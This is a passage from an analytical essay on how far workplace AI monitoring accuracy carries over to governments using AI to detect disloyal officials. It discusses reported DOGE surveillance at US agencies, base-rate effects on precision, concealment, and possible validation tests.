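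Some of the decline might not be real. Managers may be reluctant to admit to an illegal practice, and vendors may rename their products. The Commission says calling an emotion an "attitude" does not avoid the EU's ban, but a survey question about "emotion recognition" could still miss a product sold under another name. Disclosure laws can have the opposite effect. Once employers in Connecticut post more detailed notices, more workers may report that their employer monitors them, even if monitoring has not increased.

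Bans also reduce the evidence on what AI can do. As fewer employers use a tool, researchers have fewer deployments to audit and fewer company records for testing new models. Using volunteers or synthetic data may then be the only lawful way to continue a series of tests, and researchers should start doing so before the ban takes effect so that the old and new series overlap.

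## Judging whether results from employees apply to officials

*Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*, a Reuters article from April 2025, describes what may have been loyalty surveillance through ordinary office software. It reports that Trump appointees told managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), was introducing AI to monitor staff. The AI would look for language hostile to Trump or Musk, including in Microsoft Teams. Aware's software can analyse Teams messages for private employers.

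If the appointees were telling the truth, a government was monitoring its officials in roughly the way some companies monitor their staff. But the case provides almost no information about how well this works.

### What the American reports establish

Two people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters about the appointees' remarks, and a third source familiar with the EPA gave a similar account. Reuters could not independently confirm that anyone was using the AI. The White House, DOGE and Musk did not respond. The EPA said afterwards that it was looking at using AI to improve its administration and was not using it in personnel decisions made with DOGE, but it did not directly say whether it used AI to monitor staff. Some later coverage left out this uncertainty. Ivanova, for instance, wrote that according to Reuters the EPA was already using the technology.

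*Federal Workers Fear Musk's 'Efficiency' Agency Is Using AI to Spy*, by Berg and Gedeon, drew on conversations with more than two dozen federal employees, from six agencies according to Crooked Media's *The House of DOGE*. One EPA employee said managers had given staff much the same warning at a meeting. The EPA denied monitoring or transcribing calls and meetings, and again did not address AI. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, a senior official warned staff by email that someone was secretly recording virtual meetings, and that anyone unhappy with Trump's decisions should be careful about saying so. The department did not comment, and the White House denied the whole story. The Veterans Affairs email is weaker evidence about AI than the EPA reports, because it was about recording meetings, not about what anyone did with the recordings.

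The accounts from the EPA may all go back to the same few appointees. Those appointees had a reason to give the warning even if no such software existed, since the warning alone might silence critics.

Attempts to find out more had produced little by late 2026. EPIC (2025) requested records from the EPA, Veterans Affairs and DOGE, and the watchdog group American Oversight also sought information. In March 2026 PEER (2026), a group that supports environmental civil servants, asked the EPA for keyword lists, sentiment markers and any scores of employees' "agency alignment". PEER suspects that such scores exist, but its request does not confirm that they do. It said the EPA had not explained in detail how its AI systems worked or whether it used them in personnel decisions.

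GAO spent 18 months auditing DOGE's access to computer systems at six agencies. The EPA was not one of them, and Veterans Affairs never answered, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026). At four of the others, DOGE teams could get into more than 23 systems, including some for human resources, but GAO could not determine how much access they had.

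FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026) reports an October 2026 ruling that the government's human resources agency had illegally given DOGE access to records on tens of millions of past, current and aspiring federal workers. The ruling shows that DOGE could see personnel records, but not that it used AI to look for disloyalty in them. DOGE's temporary organisation ended in July 2026. More may become public, because the Supreme Court has agreed to hear a case on whether DOGE's records can stay secret.

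The evidence is strongest on intent, and it goes beyond the warnings at the EPA. Marcus's *Tulsi Gabbard demanding access to intel agency emails to find spies* summarises a Washington Post report that a team under the director of national intelligence sought emails and chat logs from American spy agencies. Unnamed insiders said the team wanted to use AI to find employees who opposed the administration's agenda. A spokesperson disputed this. FedScoop's *Court blocks OPM 'loyalty question' from use in agency job applications* (2026) reports that the government also asked civil service applicants how they would advance the president's policy priorities, until a court blocked the question in September 2026. The question involved no AI, but it suggests an interest in officials' political views.

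No one has proven that the EPA or Veterans Affairs deployed such software, and there is no evidence about its accuracy. Software could probably find insults to Trump easily. To learn whether it had found people who would disobey orders, someone would need to compare its flags with a reliable record of what those officials did later.

### Rare behaviour produces mostly false flags

The government cases lack this evidence, so any estimate of accuracy has to come from data on employees. Officials differ from employees in several ways that affect transfer, which is the degree to which results from employees would hold among officials. The effect of rarity is the easiest to calculate.

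Suppose a company uses a tool to predict which employees will resign within six months, and 5% of them will. The tool has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Suppose a government then uses a tool with the same recall and false positive rate to look for the 0.1% of its officials who would join a plot. In the last row of the table, we also assume that plotters hide well enough to halve recall to 40%.

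| Group of 10,000 people | Real cases | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees, 5% base rate | 500 | 400 | 475 | 46% | 9 |
| Officials, 0.1% base rate | 10 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% | 16 |
| Officials, with concealment | 10 | 4 | 500 | 0.8% | 8 |

As in the earlier example of leakers, rarity alone pushes precision below 2%. Lift barely reflects this problem, since it is almost the same in the last row as in the first, even though more than 99% of the flags in the last row are wrong.

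American security agencies faced this problem long before modern AI. The US National Research Council considered an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies. The Vindicator's *ARE POLYGRAPHS LYING?* reports that a polygraph sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees. Its recall would be 80%, the same as in the table, and its false positive rate would be about 16%, so only about 0.5% of the people who failed would be spies.

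Because plotters are rare, a tool to detect them is also harder to build. An employer can train a model on hundreds of past resignations, but a government may know of only a handful of past plotters. This matters less for a language model, which can draw on general knowledge of how people conspire, than for a model that learns only from past cases.

A ruler can partly avoid the problem by monitoring fewer people. Suppose he worries mainly about 200 officers who command troops near the capital, and four of them are plotting. With the original tool, he would expect about three correct flags and ten false ones, a precision of about 25%. Disaffection is also far more common than plotting, so not every kind of loyalty surveillance has to deal with a low base rate.

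### The cost of discovery and how well people hide

An employee caught looking for another job may face an awkward conversation or, at worst, lose their current one, while a soldier caught plotting may be imprisoned or killed. Higher stakes should deter more people from trying, which lowers the base rate and therefore precision. They also give those who do try more reason to hide it, which lowers recall. Both effects make workplace results too optimistic as a guide to how well AI could monitor officials.

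Nobody knows how large the second effect is, so the halving in the table is only an assumption. The effect probably differs between behaviours. A lone leaker can avoid writing anything revealing, but plotters have to persuade others to join them, which leaves some evidence in messages, meetings or the memories of people who said no. Results on leaks may therefore apply less well to officials than results on collective action.

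Loyal people also hide their conversations. Berg and Gedeon report that some State Department staff used white noise machines or ran a sink to cover theirs. At the US Agency for International Development, the acting administrator appeared in a group chat with more than 40 contractors, and staff moved to Signal and WhatsApp, much as bankers had left their monitored channels. A tool that treated a sudden drop in office messages as suspicious would have flagged much of that agency. An official who was plotting could keep sending cheerful messages on Teams and appear more loyal than frightened colleagues.

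Fear can reduce accuracy by both lowering recall and raising the false positive rate. A workplace test would show little of this effect if the staff did not know about the tool or had little to fear from it.

### Data that employers don't have

The differences discussed so far make officials harder to monitor than employees, but a government's access to more data could make monitoring easier. An employer with a tool like Sangfor's may see which job-search websites someone visits, while a government might also find out where they went that evening and who they called.

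Some of this requires no spying on private devices. Just Security warns American officials that an employer may be able to track the location of a phone it issued, monitor its texts and see whom its user calls. The Dissenter's *Elon Musk's DOGE Reportedly Installed AI To Root Out 'Disloyal' Government Employees* mentions a 2014 report of plans to scan government, financial and other databases for information on people with security clearances. Governments can also monitor systems they don't own. Harper (2026) reports in *Army CID looking for new commercial software tools to monitor darknet* that US Army criminal investigators want tools for monitoring encrypted messaging platforms. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that it could use on Americans. A dictatorship can also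 use informants and interrogations.

How much extra data helps depends on how the government combines it. Suppose the government has a second tool that uses phone and location records, has the same recall and false positive rate as the message tool, and makes errors independently of it. The table shows average results for 10,000 officials, ten of whom are plotters.

| Who gets flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
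|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone the message tool flags | 80% | 5% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Only people both tools flag | 64% | 0.25% | 6.4 | 25 | 20% |
| Anyone either tool flags | 96% | 9.75% | 9.6 | 974 | 1% |

Requiring both tools to flag a person makes precision about 13 times higher and misses fewer than two extra plotters. If concealment halved only the message tool's recall, precision would still be about 11%, compared with 0.8% for the message tool alone. Workplace results are therefore not simply an upper bound on what a government could do.

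In practice, the tools' errors would not be fully independent. An officer whose brother belongs to an opposition party might write angry messages and visit suspicious addresses without plotting anything, so both tools could wrongly flag him. Agencies may also refuse to share their data. The intelligence director's team had not obtained the messages it wanted when Marcus wrote about it.

More data doesn't help if it has little to do with disloyalty. Sternstein (2026) reports in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that the Pentagon had been preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. Critics said such analysis lacked scientific support and would compound errors. The agency that vets people for security clearances now says its research on modernising the polygraph involves no language models, facial analysis or voice analysis.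 It did not address other AI models for detecting "deceptive speech", which its researchers had described in slides.

### Whether anyone learns the truth

A government that removes a suspected plotter prevents the event that would have shown whether the suspicion was right. Because nobody knows which flags were wrong, the government's accuracy figures are less trustworthy than an employer's figures for resignations, and its monitoring tool is harder to improve.

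A government may even collect false evidence that its monitoring works. If interrogators press suspects until they confess, every flag will look correct, and a model trained on those confessions will get better at finding people who resemble earlier victims. Its measured precision could be close to 100% even if only 1% of the people it flagged were disloyal.

People can disagree about whether a suspicion was a mistake even when the crime is public. *Trump's spy chief Gabbard winds down intelligence task force* (Stewart and Landay, 2026) cites two sources who said the intelligence director's team had wrongly linked a federal security worker to pipe bombs left outside the headquarters of the two main parties in January 2021. A spokesperson denied any mistake and said the office had a legal duty to pass on a whistleblower's allegation. Nothing in the article suggests AI was involved. But officials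 who can't agree on whether this was a false positive are unlikely to agree on who was secretly disloyal.

The polygraph shows the risk of a government borrowing evidence from a setting where the truth is easier to establish. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) explains that much of the evidence for the polygraph came from investigations of specific events, such as crimes, where it distinguished lies from truth well above chance. The National Research Council nevertheless concluded that its results were too inaccurate for screening employees to find spies. Someone screening a workforce may not know whether there is anything to find, so they may have no specific event, such as a theft, to ask about.

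A government could make the same mistake with workplace tools. It might buy one because it predicts resignations well, use it to predict plots and never discover that it doesn't work for them. But a government that can't measure accuracy itself has good reason to learn from employers that can, so it might adopt better workplace tools even if it produced no useful evidence of its own.

### Why a ruler might act on flags that are mostly wrong

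The consequences of being flagged affect how accurate a tool has to be, though they don't directly change its accuracy. If a tool's precision were 1.6%, a ruler who acted on every flag would harm about 62 innocent officials for each plotter he caught. If concealment halved recall, the number would be about 125. Few employers could dismiss so many innocent people without serious legal and financial trouble.

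A ruler might accept these numbers if a coup would kill him and losing the officials would do him little harm. He could move all 508 people flagged in the second row of the earlier table away from weapons and secrets instead of imprisoning them. This would affect about 5% of his officials and remove eight of the ten plotters from those positions, even if he didn't know which eight they were.

*Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011) models a dictator who has poor information about his enemies and knowingly kills and imprisons people who are not enemies. It compares the model with the formerly secret archives on Stalin's three major repressions. In this account, bad information leads to more repression of innocent people. A tool's low precision therefore doesn't show that a dictator would not use it.

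Democracies face a milder version of this choice. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes agencies that must either put many loyal employees' careers at risk or run expensive investigations to find the few real threats among everyone who fails a polygraph test. An agency that investigates makes fewer false accusations but needs many more staff.

Acting on every flag can still backfire. If 2% of the 500 innocent people turned against the ruler because of how he treated them, he would have ten new enemies, as many as he started with. If concealment halved recall, he would catch only four of the original ten. The new enemies might be less dangerous if he had already taken away their access to weapons. He would also lose some of his most capable staff, and those who remained might become afraid to report bad news.

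Governments sometimes punish officials for what they have said, which requires no prediction of what they will do. According to Marcus, the US government fired more than 100 intelligence employees in 2025 over messages they had written in official chatrooms, after a conservative activist published the logs. In such cases, the relevant workplace result is how well a tool finds a certain kind of message. That should transfer to officials better than results on predicting behaviour.

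### Fear without accurate detection

Monitoring can also change behaviour without catching anyone. A Veterans Affairs employee told CNN (2025) that it was "very unlikely", though not impossible, that anyone was recording them in the office. But the employee had stopped reading news sites on the work computer at lunch, and would walk to the other side of the office to say anything critical of the administration. NPR's *GSA staff facing massive cuts and fears of 'nonstop' surveillance* (2025) reports that some staff at the General Services Administration, which manages government buildings and purchasing, stopped discussing planned job cuts over email or internal messaging because they feared monitoring and retaliation. The agency said it had no plans to surveil employees.

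This caution is reasonable even if detection is unlikely. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance that a critical message will get her fired, and that being fired would cost her $500,000 in future pay and pension. Her expected loss of $5,000 is a high price for complaining about a policy. The calculation depends on what she believes about the tool, so it would be the same even if the tool did not exist.

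This silence could make a coup or a collective refusal harder to organize. According to Singh, soldiers obey a ruler they dislike partly because they don't know that others dislike him too. Officials who stop talking to each other can't learn that others share their dislike, so monitoring software could give a ruler some protection even if it never identified a plotter.

The evidence for this is thin because it comes from a few people who chose to speak to reporters during mass layoffs, when fear of dismissal might have made them cautious even without rumours about monitoring. They also kept talking despite the rumours. The Veterans Affairs employee gave up some privacy and convenience, but someone determined to leak a document or organise a refusal might accept much greater losses. Among employees, the pooled studies found that monitoring was associated with slightly more counterproductive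 behaviour, so deterrence may be weak where the penalties are small.

Workplace accuracy scores can't measure this effect. An anonymous survey would be a better indicator if it asked officials what they had stopped writing or saying, and how likely they thought someone was to notice. If self-censorship rose while scores on a frozen test stayed flat, fear would be a more likely explanation for the rise than better AI.

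### Tests that could support or undermine the analogy

Researchers could partly test the analogy with military or civil-service data that a government had collected for a legitimate purpose, such as planning recruitment. They would rank several tools by how well they predict resignations at companies, then rank them again using a civil service's personnel records. If the order stayed the same, workplace tests would at least help to show which tools a government would find most useful. The orders would match by chance one time in six with three tools, but only one time in 120 with five.

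The test has to be modified for soldiers because most can't simply resign. The date a soldier's term ends will predict departure very well, so any tool that uses it will look accurate. A fair test would include only soldiers whose terms end within, say, the next year, and measure how well the tool predicts which of them will re-enlist. Some signals that predict departures from companies may fail this test. In Hess's data, people who worked fewer hours were more likely to leave, but a soldier can't easily work fewer hours.

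For a yearly indicator, it matters more whether improvements among employees carry over to officials. Suppose a new model raises recall from 40% to 60% among employees at a fixed number of flags, but only from 40% to 42% among officials. The new model would rank first in both groups, but the workplace series would greatly exaggerate the improvement in monitoring officials. Researchers should compare the size of the gains in both groups as well as how the tools rank.

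If the tools predicted officials' resignations well, that would only weakly support claims that they could detect leaks or plots, because officials who plan to resign have little more to hide than employees who plan to do so. Security-clearance records could provide a harder test. The agencies that vet clearance holders may have confirmed cases of people mishandling classified documents, and researchers could check whether the tools that best detect leaks by employees are also the best at finding these cases. The confirmed cases would again exclude people who were never caught, and the tests would need the same protections as tests on company data.

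Role play could show how much concealment affects detection. Researchers could offer some volunteers $50 for escaping detection and others $1,000. If a tool caught 80% of the first group and 75% of the second, workplace results might still hold at moderately higher stakes. If it caught only 40% of the second group, that would be strong evidence against applying workplace results to officials without a large correction. In either case, the volunteers' stakes would be far lower than officials', since no ethical experiment can threaten volunteers with prison.

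Results from employees would also apply less well to officials if messages added little to the other data a government has. Researchers could test this by asking volunteers for their messages and location records, then measuring how much the messages improve detection. If location records alone worked nearly as well, even rapid progress at reading office chats would be a poor guide to a government's abilities.

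Old secret-police archives mostly record whom the police suspected, so a model that matched them perfectly might have learned only to repeat the police's mistakes. To test the tools on real plots, researchers would need cases confirmed by independent evidence, such as the plotters' own papers or testimony they gave after the regime fell. There may be too few of these cases to distinguish a good tool from a mediocre one.
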